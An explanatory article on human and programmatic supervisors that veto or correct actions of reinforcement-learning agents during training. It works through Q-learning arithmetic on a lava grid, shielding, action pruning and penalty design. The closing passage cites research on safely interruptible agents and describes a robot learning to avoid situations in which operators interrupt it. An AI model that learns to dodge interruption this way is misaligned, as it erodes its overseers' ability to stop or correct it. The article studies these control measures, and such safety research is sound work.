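# Human Teachers as Safety Supervisors for Reinforcement Learning

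## How an agent learns by trial and error, and where a human can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a number, called the reward, after each one. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a video game or a real robot arm with a table in front of it. No one shows the agent the right action, so it learns which actions earn high rewards by trying them, and some of the actions it tries can break the arm. A human supervisor can limit the damage by watching the agent while it learns, stopping some actions before they take effect (a veto) and changing the rewards it receives. Researchers have tried versions of this since the early 1990s, at first mostly to speed up learning. Later work has the harder aim of getting an agent through its whole training without a serious accident.

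The difficulty lies in what the agent stores and in how each step changes it.

### The task as a grid

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

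The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 a step after that. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. Learning means finding a policy with as high an expected return as possible.

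*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal brings a reward of +1, falling into lava brings −200, and every other cell brings 0. Two digits give each cell's column and row, in that order, so moving down from 34 leads to 33, and moving right from 33 leads into lava at 43. To work through the arithmetic, suppose the goal is at 32, directly below 33, and each episode starts at 34 and ends at the goal or in the lava. The best policy is then to move down twice, for a return of 0.9 from the start.

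### Three episodes by hand

An agent that had a map could work this out without moving. A *model-free* agent has no map and builds none. One common kind keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. All entries start at zero here. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins developed in 1989, changes one entry after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of the field, give the rule as

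Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has landed in, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. The square bracket holds the gap between a fresh estimate and the old one. The learning rate α, again between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the agent closes at once. When an episode ends there is no next state and the maximum counts as zero.

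With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the first steps of a possible run look like this:

| Episode | Move | Reward | Calculation | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34, down to 33 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) | Q(34, down) = 0 |
| 1 | 33, right into lava | −200 | 0 + 0.5 × (−200 − 0) | Q(33, right) = −100 |
| 2 | 34, down to 33 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) | Q(34, down) = 0 |
| 2 | 33, down to goal | +1 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) | Q(33, down) = 0.5 |
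| 3 | 34, down to 33 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) | Q(34, down) = 0.225 |

In the third row, the entry for moving into cell 33 stays at zero even though cell 33 now has an entry of −100. The update uses the maximum over the four actions available in 33, and three of them are still at zero. Positive values therefore spread backwards through the table, from the goal to 33 and from 33 to 34, while the lava lowers only the entry for the action that leads into it. That entry is also still too mild; a second fall would lower it to −150 and a third to −175, each closing half the remaining distance to −200.

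### Exploration, and the price of it

After the second episode, the highest entry in cell 33 belongs to "down". An agent that always chose the action with the highest entry would always go down from there and never find out whether a reward of +5 lay to the left. So it must sometimes try actions that look worse, which is called exploration. Two simple methods are common. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but takes a random one with a small probability ε. A softmax agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its Q-value, so it chooses actions with higher Q-values more often.

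After the first fall in the lava grid, the softmax agent gives "right" in cell 33 a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, so it practically never chooses that move again. The ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 still walks into the lava on 2.5 percent of its visits to that cell, because it picks at random on one step in ten and one in four random picks is "right". The table is correct enough by then, but random picks ignore it, so lowering the entry for "right" further doesn't reduce that rate.

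Q-learning also leaves this risk out of its estimates, since the maximum in its rule assumes that the agent will behave perfectly from the next step on. A close relative, Sarsa, makes no such assumption. Its rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a′ is now the action the agent really takes next. (The name spells out what the rule needs: state, action, reward, state, action.) Suppose that in the third episode the agent goes down from 34 and then, exploring, goes right. Q-learning sets Q(34, down) to 0.225 as before. Sarsa sets it to 0.5 × 0.9 × (−100) = −45. One careless move in cell 33 has made the cell above it look dangerous too.

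The standard example of the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa is a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and its exploration occasionally takes it over. Sarsa learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward per episode during training. If ε shrinks gradually towards zero, both end up on the shortest path. Textbooks call Sarsa on-policy because it evaluates the policy the agent is following, including its exploration, and Q-learning off-policy because it evaluates a different one. The distinction becomes important when a supervisor replaces the agent's actions, because the agent then executes actions it didn't choose.

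### Why the first fall has to happen

Under either rule, the agent has no warning before its first fall. Until then, the entry for going right from cell 33 is zero, the same as for going left onto an empty cell. Each update uses the reward just received to change only the entry for the action just taken, so moves elsewhere can't lower that entry. An agent might avoid the lava by luck, for example by finding the goal first and then preferring "down". With ε = 0.1, it would still have about a 92 percent chance of falling at least once in its next hundred visits to cell 33. If it avoided the lava for longer than that, the entry for going right would still be zero. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the correct values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which includes stepping into the lava.

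Other families of algorithm also have to receive the −200 before they can learn from it. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without a table of values. They play out episodes, add up the rewards that followed each action, and make the actions with high totals more likely. Actor-critic methods store both a policy (the actor) and an estimate V(s) of each state's value (the critic). After each step they compute the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), and make the action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative. Large modern agents also replace the table with a neural network, which applies what the agent learns in one situation to similar ones. This helps a little, because a fall into one lava pit may keep the agent out of others like it.

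*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states that a model-free agent without prior knowledge will not avoid a catastrophic action, meaning one the supervisor finds unacceptable even once, unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. There are several ways to supply prior knowledge. A designer could enter −200 for stepping into lava in the agent's table beforehand, which works if the designer knows where all the lava is. The agent could make its mistakes in a simulator, but Saunders and colleagues doubted that this would cover the cases that matter most, because tasks involving people are the most dangerous and people are very hard to simulate. The agent could also start by imitating a human. This is far safer than starting with random behaviour, but small departures from the human's example can still be unsafe, and the reinforcement learning that follows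 can bring the dangerous actions back. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that model-based agents, which learn to predict the consequences of actions, have some advantage in avoiding catastrophes. They concluded that for a model-free agent in a complicated real setting, only a person ready to intervene could prevent every accident.

### What a person in the middle can change

Everything in the update rules comes from the agent's own action and from two things the environment sends back, the new state and the reward. A person who controls the connection between agent and environment can therefore alter three things: the state the agent sees, the action sent to the environment, and the reward returned. Abel and colleagues build their framework on this. They treat the agent as a function that takes in a state and a reward and outputs an action, and they wrap it in a "protocol program" that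 has the same inputs and outputs but can consult the human. The human can alter any one or more of the three signals, which gives seven families of methods. At one extreme, the human chooses every action and the agent does nothing.

The human can alter the state by removing confusing details from the agent's description of its surroundings or adding useful features to it. The human can also replace the surroundings altogether. In one of the protocols, the agent trains in a simulator while the human watches, and moves to the real environment only when the human judges it ready. The human can alter the action by vetoing the one the agent proposes, and may substitute a safe one. Altering the reward includes both penalizing bad proposals and reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide learning. The signals work well together. Suppose the human stops the agent at the edge of the lava,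 reports that it is still in cell 33 and returns −200. The first update again brings Q(33, right) to −100, without the agent touching the lava.

The agent cannot tell that any of this has happened, because it receives only a state and a numerical reward and cannot separate the human's contribution from the environment's. Abel and colleagues value this because the same protocol then works with any learning algorithm. They acknowledge that the agent cannot ask its teacher useful questions, since it has no representation of the teacher, and that a teacher who may not look inside the agent cannot fit the advice to what it has already learned.

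Methods that modify the agent's internals can use advice in more places. Najar and Chetouani list four stages at which advice can enter: the reward function, the value function, the policy, and the agent's next decision. An outsider can change the reward and the decision at the connection between the agent and its environment. Changing the value function or the policy directly requires access to the agent's stored numbers, and usually code written for that particular algorithm.

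A supervisor can also share control of the action with the agent. In *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (2002), Rosenstein and Barto sent the environment a weighted mixture of the agent's action and the supervisor's, and gave the agent more weight in regions it had visited often. They tested this on a simulated ship that had to reach a goal through a current. The supervisor was a crude program that always steered straight at the goal and took 1,111 seconds, when the best possible time was 536.6. But a supervisor can be useful without being good at the task. The mixture reached the goal on the first trial, which is nearly impossible for reinforcement learning alone, and the agent went on to perform much better than the supervisor.

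### Early advice-takers

The idea of instructing a machine is older than modern reinforcement learning. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine might be taught like a child, and in 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker" that would learn by being told. By Najar and Chetouani's account, the first working system of this kind, from 1981, took written rules and rules of thumb for a card-playing program. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) had a teacher name actions during learning, which the program reinforced as if they had earned a reward. In the same year, Lin's *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992) tested teaching as one of several ways to speed up learners that converged too slowly. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer watch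 a Q-learner and occasionally give it advice in a simple programming language with if-then rules and loops. Their system built the advice into the neural network that held the Q-values, and later experience could refine or override it. Good advice raised the expected reward at any stage of training. Most of this work was not mainly about safety, but Rosenstein and Barto describe one exception. Benbrahim and Franklin, training a two-legged robot to walk, placed ready-made controllers called "guardians" between the learner and the robot's joints. Whenever a command broke a constraint, a guardian changed it before the robot moved.

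## Deciding what to forbid and blocking it

Before a supervisor can veto anything, someone has to decide which actions to forbid. Saunders and colleagues left this to the person watching, who had to tell catastrophic actions from poor ones. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go well below the speed limit, but it may not hit a pedestrian, even at the start of training. Abel and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that is orders of magnitude worse than any other mistake. The supervisor should allow most poor actions, because an agent that learns by trial and error needs to make some errors. Forbidding too much also produces a useless agent, such as the car in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) that stands at the side of the road forever.

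It is less obvious whether to judge the action or its outcome. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Paul Christiano (2016) defined a catastrophe as an event that must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. But he wanted the label to apply only if the agent had made a terrible decision in a situation people had a right to expect it to handle. He also assumed that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter objected that this cannot hold if the judge looks only at outcomes, because some possible environment would produce the bad outcome whatever the agent did. For the assumption to hold, either the environment must have limits or the judge must also consider the agent's action. Designers of self-driving cars face the same problem when another driver causes a crash. According to Krasowski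 and colleagues, they often adopt a weaker standard that does not count an unavoidable collision against the car if someone else caused it.

Saunders and colleagues had to invent catastrophes for their experiments because an agent's death in an Atari game does no real harm. In Pong, where the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, they forbade it to move the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent was not allowed to shoot the barriers that shelter it, and in Road Runner, it was not allowed to lose a life on the first level. The Space Invaders rule could have hurt the agent's performance, because a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it. Their agent did not seem to use this strategy, and the rule did not harm its performance.

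### Accidents with early causes

Saunders and colleagues chose only locally avoidable catastrophes, which a supervisor can prevent by changing the action just before they would happen. In Pong, moving up at the last moment keeps the paddle out of the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. Losing a point often can't be prevented this way, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames before the ball reached the paddle. A supervisor would have to understand the game well to catch that mistake, but anyone can see that a paddle is near the bottom of the screen.

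Abel and colleagues made the same point with a car, which can avoid an obstacle by braking at the last second only if it is moving slowly. RAC's *Stopping distances*, a guide from a British motoring organisation, gives a stopping distance of 40 feet (12 metres) at 20 mph and 315 feet (96 metres) at 70 mph. The official British figures allow the driver 0.67 seconds to react, in which the car covers about 6 metres at 20 mph and 21 metres at 70 mph, so the braking itself takes 6 metres at the lower speed and 75 metres at the higher one. If a supervisor overrides the car and brakes 20 metres before a wall, the car stops in time at 20 mph but crashes at 70 mph.

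To save the fast car, the supervisor has to forbid an earlier action. Krasowski and colleagues count an action as safe only if every state it can lead to is safe and still offers at least one safe action. At 70 mph and 60 metres from the wall, the car has no safe action left, so the action that brought it there was unsafe, even though the car had not yet crashed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) extends this reasoning to environments where outcomes are partly random. It defines the risk of an action as the probability of an accident if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible, and it forbids actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Both calculations need a model of the environment, but a human supervisor has to make the same assessment by judgement.

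### Time to react

The supervisor also has to notice the danger and respond while a different action can still help. Brake's *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances* reports an estimate that drivers take 1.5 seconds on average to perceive, recognise and react to an emergency, more than double the official 0.67. The difference adds 25 metres to the stopping distance at 70 mph. An Atari game at normal speed runs through 90 frames in 1.5 seconds.

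Saunders and colleagues therefore slowed their games down while a person was watching. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds on average to process each observation. Researchers can slow down a computer game, but not a task that is fast by nature. Even when they can slow a task down, the agent may gather experience too slowly for training to be practical.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already warned that an agent's exploratory actions might be too fast or too numerous for people to judge, and that the agent needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. Christiano assumed that nobody has time to review a proposed action while the agent is operating. In his model, people judge records of behaviour, including invented ones, and the agent has to learn from those judgements before it acts.

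### Substituting an action or refusing it

A supervisor who has time can replace the proposed action with a safe one. The supervisor can also refuse the proposed action, in which case the environment receives no action and the agent has to choose again from the same state.

Saunders and colleagues used both methods. In Pong they always replaced a blocked action with "up". In Space Invaders they removed "fire" from the agent's action, so "left and fire" became "left". In Road Runner they blocked the action, penalized the agent and let it choose again. A program trained on the human's decisions took over the blocking and rated how dangerous each action was. It never blocked the action it rated least dangerous, so the agent always had a move left.

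Refusal is easier for the supervisor, who has to recognise a bad action but needn't know a good one. It does require an environment that stays put when no action is taken, such as a grid world or a paused game. A car at 70 mph carries on at that speed if it gets no new command. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers usually count "no action" as one of the available actions, and in a moving system it may be the dangerous one.

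Substituting a safe action works while things are moving, if someone can supply one in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) used a program called a shield, which blocks actions based on formal safety rules instead of human judgement. In the basic version, the shield replaces a forbidden action with a fixed safe one. In an extended version, the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, which keeps the executed action closer to the agent's own choice. Pranger and Könighofer suggest braking, doing nothing where that is safe, or picking the safe action with the highest Q-value. Any substitute can make the agent perform worse. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this kind of shield can force a safe but inferior policy on the agent in dangerous situations.

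Krasowski and colleagues compared several ways of correcting actions on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small drone. They ran five learning algorithms ten times each. One method replaced the agent's proposed action with a random safe one, another replaced it with the closest safe one, and a third, called masking, removed unsafe actions before the agent chose. All three methods prevented every safety violation. On the drone task, random substitution earned the most reward on average and intervened less often than closest-action substitution.

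The closest safe action usually lies right at the edge of what is safe. Krasowski and colleagues found that an agent corrected this way often had few safe actions left on the next step, and very few after several unsafe proposals in a row. They did not test refusal, and a program that could calculate the safe actions made all the corrections.

Masking would suit human supervisors badly because they would have to judge every available action at every step, not just the proposed one. It also needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of permitted actions. Pranger and Könighofer offer both masking and substitution in their software, and note that substitution works with any learning algorithm but may bias what the agent learns.

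### The pruning program on the lava grid

The action-pruning program of Abel and colleagues works by refusal. It repeats four steps:

1. Pass the current state and reward to the agent and receive a proposed action.
2. Check whether this action is forbidden in this state.
3. If it is, send nothing to the environment, give the agent the same state again with a penalty, and wait for another proposal.
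4. If it is not, execute the action.

In the version for preventing catastrophes, the program also stores every forbidden pair of state and action in a table. Take the lava grid again, with the agent starting at 34, lava at 43 and the goal at 32, and suppose the agent proposes the forbidden move twice:

| State and reward given to the agent | Proposed action | Decision | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
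| 34, 0 | down | supervisor allows it | down, to 33 |
| 33, 0 | right | supervisor vetoes it; pair enters the table | none |
| 33, −200 | right | program finds the pair in the table and vetoes it | none |
| 33, −200 | down | supervisor allows it | down, to the goal |

The supervisor has to veto "right" from cell 33 only once, because the program then vetoes every later attempt. Abel and colleagues expected the human to watch until the agent had attempted each catastrophic action once. The human could then "retire" and leave all the blocking to the program.

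A single lava cell with open ground on every side has four neighbours, so it needs four entries in the table. Collecting them can take a long time, because an agent that has learned the way from 34 to the goal has little reason to visit the far side of the lava, and even there it may only rarely propose the fatal move. The supervisor also can't tell from the table whether it is complete, since it omits both harmless pairs and forbidden pairs that the agent has never tried. A supervisor who knew the position of every lava cell could check, but could also have filled in the table before training began. The program is more useful to someone who recognises lava only when the agent is about to step into it.

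A table also works only if the agent meets the same states again. For tasks with endlessly many states, such as driving from camera images, Abel and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a trained classifier.

### How wrong the supervisor's estimates can be

Abel and colleagues also wanted to prune poor actions, which can speed up learning. This requires the supervisor to estimate each action's value. In a given state, T(a) is the true value of action a, meaning the return from taking it once and acting perfectly afterwards, and E(a) is the supervisor's estimate, assumed to be off by at most β. The supervisor keeps every action whose estimate is within 2β of the highest estimate in that state and prunes the rest.

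Let "best" be the truly best action and "top" the one with the highest estimate. They may be different actions. Then

E(best) ≥ T(best) − β ≥ T(top) − β ≥ E(top) − 2β

The outer two inequalities hold because no estimate is off by more than β, and the middle one because no action is truly worth more than the best. So the estimate for the best action always lies within 2β of the highest estimate, and the rule never prunes it. For any action a that the rule keeps,

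T(a) ≥ E(a) − β ≥ E(top) − 3β ≥ E(best) − 3β ≥ T(best) − 4β

Every action that is not blocked is therefore at most 4β worse than the best one. The worst case occurs when the supervisor overrates a bad action by β and underrates the best action by β.

On the lava grid, this rule works even with very crude estimates. From cell 33, "down" is worth 1 and "right" is worth −200, a difference of 201. With β at 50, the rule prunes anything more than 200 below the best, so it is certain to prune the step into the lava. A supervisor whose estimates are off by 50 can therefore keep the agent out of the lava despite knowing almost nothing about which route is good, since no route earns more than 1.

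The supervisor has to know β, or at least not underestimate it. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9, and the supervisor estimates them at 9.4 and 9.6, so both estimates are off by 0.6. A supervisor who believed β was only 0.05 would keep only actions estimated at 9.5 or above, and would prune the better action.

### Small losses that add up

Abel and colleagues claimed something stronger as well: that the value of the agent's whole policy, at every point in its training, stays within 4β of the best possible value. This claim is false. Their proof limits the cost of a single bad choice followed by perfect behaviour. An agent that chooses badly at every step can lose up to 4β now, another 4β discounted by γ on the next step, and so on. The total can reach

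4β + γ4β + γ²4β + … = 4β / (1 − γ)

A counterexample needs only one state and two actions. Both actions lead back to the same state, one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Always taking the rewarded action gives a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Taking the other action once and the rewarded one ever after gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Suppose β is 0.25 and the supervisor estimates these values as 9.75 and 9.25, each off by exactly 0.25. The rule keeps every action with an estimate of at least 9.75 − 0.5 = 9.25, so it keeps both.

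An agent that always takes the worse surviving action earns 0, whereas the claim implies that every policy using only surviving actions is worth at least 10 − 4 × 0.25 = 9. The agent's loss of 10 equals 4β/(1 − γ), so no smaller limit can hold in general.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) was well known by then. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened Bertsekas's 1987 bound on the loss of an agent that always picks the action that looks best according to imperfect estimates. *Upper bounds on policy loss* gives a version for estimates of each state's value. If these are off by at most α, the agent loses at most 2γα/(1 − γ), or 18α when γ is 0.9. The pruning rule guarantees less because it lets the agent take any surviving action, not just the one that looks best.

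In practice, the mistake may do little harm to an agent that learns well, since it can still find the best policy after pruning. But the guarantee is much weaker than Abel and colleagues stated, especially for agents that look far ahead. With γ at 0.99, the possible loss is 400β instead of 4β.

### Experiments with programs as supervisors

Abel and colleagues wrote programs to act as the supervisor in their two experiments instead of using a person. They expected that a person would have a huge amount of work and would slow training down too much.

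The first experiment tested protection from catastrophe in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong in which the agent receives numbers instead of images. Abel and colleagues gave the paddle a speed limit and attached a large negative reward to breaking it. They used a standard policy-gradient agent and ran 16 trials. In the pruned condition, a program blocked any proposed action that would break the limit. In the other condition, the agent could break the limit and receive the penalty. The unprotected agent gradually learned to keep its speed down and performed almost as well as the pruned one after 400,000 actions, but its total return over all of training was about five times worse.

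Much of that gap is unsurprising, since only the unprotected agent could lose reward by speeding. The more informative result is that blocking did not seem to disturb learning, even though the pruned agent's actions repeatedly failed to have their usual effect. The program's task was also easy, since it only had to compare a speed with a limit, and a person could have read the speed directly from the game's data.

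The second experiment used pruning to save time. In Taxi, the agent drives around a 10 × 10 grid, picks up a passenger and drops them at a destination. Dropping the passenger in the wrong place is a mistake but not a catastrophe. The program blocked this action, left the taxi where it was and returned a reward of −0.01, so the agent avoided exploring many useless situations. Abel and colleagues tried this with Q-learning and with R-MAX, which builds a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Both algorithms collected substantially more reward with pruning. R-MAX gained the most and effectively solved the task within a few episodes.

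These results show what a veto can do when the supervisor never tires or overlooks anything. Saunders and colleagues put real people in the role later in 2017. Another line of work has kept the program as supervisor and made it more capable. Pranger and Könighofer recently trained agents on a lava grid with slippery tiles, where the agent had a 10 percent chance of sliding sideways whichever action it took. Their program calculated the risk of every action before training and masked any action above a risk threshold, which was 1 percent in one condition and 0.1 percent in another. In effect, this kept the agent a minimum distance from the lava. Averaged over five runs, the agents with masking earned high rewards early and fell in only a few times. The agent without masking also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. The software still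 has to list every state of the environment, which limits it to small environments.

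## What the learner should record after a veto

Each learning update needs a state, an action, a reward and a next state. After a veto, the recorded action could be the one the agent proposed or the one the environment executed, if there was one. Krasowski and colleagues list four options. The learner can store the executed action with the reward it earned, credit that reward to the proposed action, credit the proposed action but add a penalty, or make two updates, one for the executed action and one for the penalized proposal. Researchers had not settled on any of these. Of the 17 general methods in the survey that correct an action after the agent proposes it, five credit the proposed action, six add a penalty, two store the executed action, and four fit none of these descriptions.

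### The same veto, recorded four ways

Take the lava grid again, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. In cell 33, "down" leads to the goal and earns +1, and "right" leads into the lava. This time the supervisor replaces "right" with "down" instead of refusing it, and every entry in the agent's table starts at 5. Designers sometimes choose such optimistic starting values because they make every untried action look attractive, so the agent tries them all. Suppose the agent proposes "right" from cell 33 three times, and the supervisor replaces it each time:

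| What the learner records | "right" after three vetoes | "down" after three vetoes | Where "right" ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action only | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Proposed action with the safe outcome | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Proposed action with a penalty of −1 | 0.625 | 5 | 0 |
| Executed action, and proposed action with the penalty | 0.625 | 1.5 | 0 |

If the agent stores only the executed action, its entry for "right" in cell 33 stays at 5, because the environment never executes "right". The other entries in the cell fall towards their true values as the agent tries them. Soon "right" has the highest entry, and an agent that picks the highest entry proposes it on every later visit. The inflated entry also affects other cells. Q-learning uses the highest entry in cell 33 to update the cell above, so Q(34, down) settles at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 0.9.

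This record does less harm if the starting values are zero. The first trip to the goal raises the value of "down" above that of "right", and afterwards the agent proposes moving into the lava only when it explores at random. But it hasn't learned to avoid the lava, so the supervisor has to stay for as long as the agent keeps exploring at random.

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) offers a remedy for the inflated entry. Its Q-learner chooses only among permitted actions, and its update rule takes the maximum only over the actions permitted in the next state. On the lava grid, Q(34, down) would then settle at 0.9 regardless of the value stored for "right". This works when a program computes the forbidden actions in advance, but a human supervisor's list of them is rarely complete.

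Crediting the proposed action with the safe outcome teaches the agent that "right" leads to the goal. The entries for "right" and "down" both approach 1, so when the supervisor leaves, the agent has a roughly even chance of walking into the lava on its next visit. Starting values of zero make this worse. If the agent proposes "right" first, the veto raises that entry to 0.5 while "down" stays at zero, so the agent keeps proposing "right" until the supervisor leaves. It then walks into the lava on its first unsupervised visit, and only then does the entry fall, from about 1 to −99.5.

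With the penalty, the recorded outcome is 1 − 1 = 0, and the entry for "right" settles one point below the entry for "down". It is still far above the true value of −200, but it only has to be lower than the entry for some permitted action for the agent to prefer that action. The agent keeps this preference after the supervisor has gone, although random exploration can still take it into the lava. Making two updates also lets the agent learn about "down" from the supervisor's correction. In the experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, adding a penalty at each correction improved training.

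The best action to record also depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning can learn from any executed action, whoever chose it. On-policy methods assume that the agent's own policy chose the action, so Krasowski and colleagues expect them to do better with the proposed action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that the critic learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal.

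### After the supervisor has gone

Crediting the proposed action is sound if the supervisor never leaves. The correction is then a fixed part of the agent's environment, and the agent only needs to do well in that environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained this way converges to the best safe policy, provided the program correcting it prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. *FAITH* (2026) applies the same idea to complex simulated systems. Its agent learns from its proposed actions with no safety penalty, and the correcting program stays in place after training.

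A human teacher usually intends to stop supervising eventually, but the learner may not be safe alone. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding, while a program changed each unsafe command just enough to make it safe. When they removed the program, robots trained with a standard actor-critic method collided in 98 percent of episodes. The program had corrected many different commands to the same safe command, so unsafe commands had earned the same rewards as safe ones.

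Researchers call this effect action aliasing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares its effects under two designs. If the designer treats the correction as part of the environment, the critic has to learn the correction's effect indirectly. Treating the correction as part of the policy lets the critic evaluate the corrected action, but a small change to an unsafe proposal may leave that action the same, which gives the agent no information about which direction to improve in.

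Gadipudi and colleagues made two changes. First, they switched to an algorithm that learns only from executed actions and never takes a maximum over actions missing from its data, so overestimating the value of an untried action can't distort what it learns. Second, they added examples of near-collisions, which were almost absent from the data because the program had kept the robots apart. They constructed such situations, used the program to choose an action in each, and trained the policy to imitate those choices.

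Robots that sensed only their surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test episodes without the program. Robots that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8.3 percent of episodes. With an earlier method, which instead adds safety terms to the reward, robots with local sensing collided in up to 44 percent of episodes. The remedy would take a lot of work with a human supervisor, who would have to look at each invented situation, whereas a program can judge any number of them.

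### How large the penalty must be

If the supervisor replaces a vetoed action with one the agent could have chosen itself, any penalty, however small, is enough to teach the agent in the long run not to propose the vetoed action. Suppose the agent proposes "right" and the supervisor substitutes "down". The agent then gets whatever "down" brings, minus the penalty, so proposing "down" is always better.

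A refusal is different because it leaves the agent where it was. Let V(s) be the value of the best permitted plan from state s, and r the reward the agent receives for a refused proposal. An agent that makes one forbidden proposal and then follows the best plan gets

r + γV(s)

This is worse than following the plan at once only if r + γV(s) < V(s), which means

r < (1 − γ)V(s)

In the lava grid, V(33) is 1 and γ is 0.9, so r must be below 0.1. Even a reward of zero works, because each refusal delays the goal by a step.

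In many tasks, however, each step costs something. Suppose a step costs 1, γ is 0.99, and the goal is between ten and eleven steps away, so that V(s) is about −10. The threshold is now 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1. The supervisor may think of −0.05 as a penalty, but it costs the agent less than walking does:

| Reward for a refused proposal | One refusal, then the best plan | Refusals forever |
|---|---|---|
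| −0.05 | −0.05 + 0.99 × (−10) = −9.95 | −0.05 / 0.01 = −5 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.99 × (−10) = −10 | −0.1 / 0.01 = −10 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 + 0.99 × (−10) = −10.1 | −0.2 / 0.01 = −20 |

With a penalty of −0.05 per veto, the agent's best plan is to stand beside the lava and propose the same forbidden step forever. The agent stays safe but never does its task, and the supervisor can never stop supervising. Abel and colleagues returned −0.01 for a blocked action in their Taxi experiment. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of that size would deter endless repetition only in states worth more than −1.

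The supervisor rarely knows V(s), but the worst reward for any permitted step, m, is enough to set the penalty. If m is negative, no permitted plan can be worth less than m/(1 − γ), so the threshold (1 − γ)V(s) is never below m. Any penalty below m therefore works in every state. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step, a penalty of −1.01 is enough.

A much larger penalty can make Sarsa avoid cell 33 altogether, even though the supervisor has made it safe. This can happen if the update uses the action the agent proposes next. With random picks on one step in ten, penalties of −200 for proposing "right" average −5 per visit, which far outweighs the +1 at the goal. With a penalty of −1, the average is only −0.025. This doesn't happen under Q-learning, because its update uses only the highest entry for the cell.

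In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) avoid choosing a penalty. Their Q-learner sets the target for a rejected action to zero and makes an ordinary update for the action executed in its place. They prove that this converges to the best policy within the permitted actions, provided no reward is negative. This condition is essential because, if every permitted plan were worth −10, a target of zero would make the rejected action look best. One of their own test tasks had an average return of −21.4, so the proof does not cover that task unless they shifted the rewards for training.

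With continuous actions, such as the force on a motor, a constant penalty may not be enough. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs in which a program corrected most of the agent's early actions to the same few safe ones. As a result, the critic estimated the same value for every action, and learning stopped. A constant penalty would not help if all the nearby actions were forbidden too, because they would all receive the same penalty. A penalty that grows with the distance from the permitted actions shows the agent in which direction to adjust its action.

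### Learning as if no one had intervened

A supervisor's corrections can also change how the agent behaves towards supervision itself. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator, who only wants to keep the robot dry, shuts it down and carries it indoors without a reward. The interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay inside.

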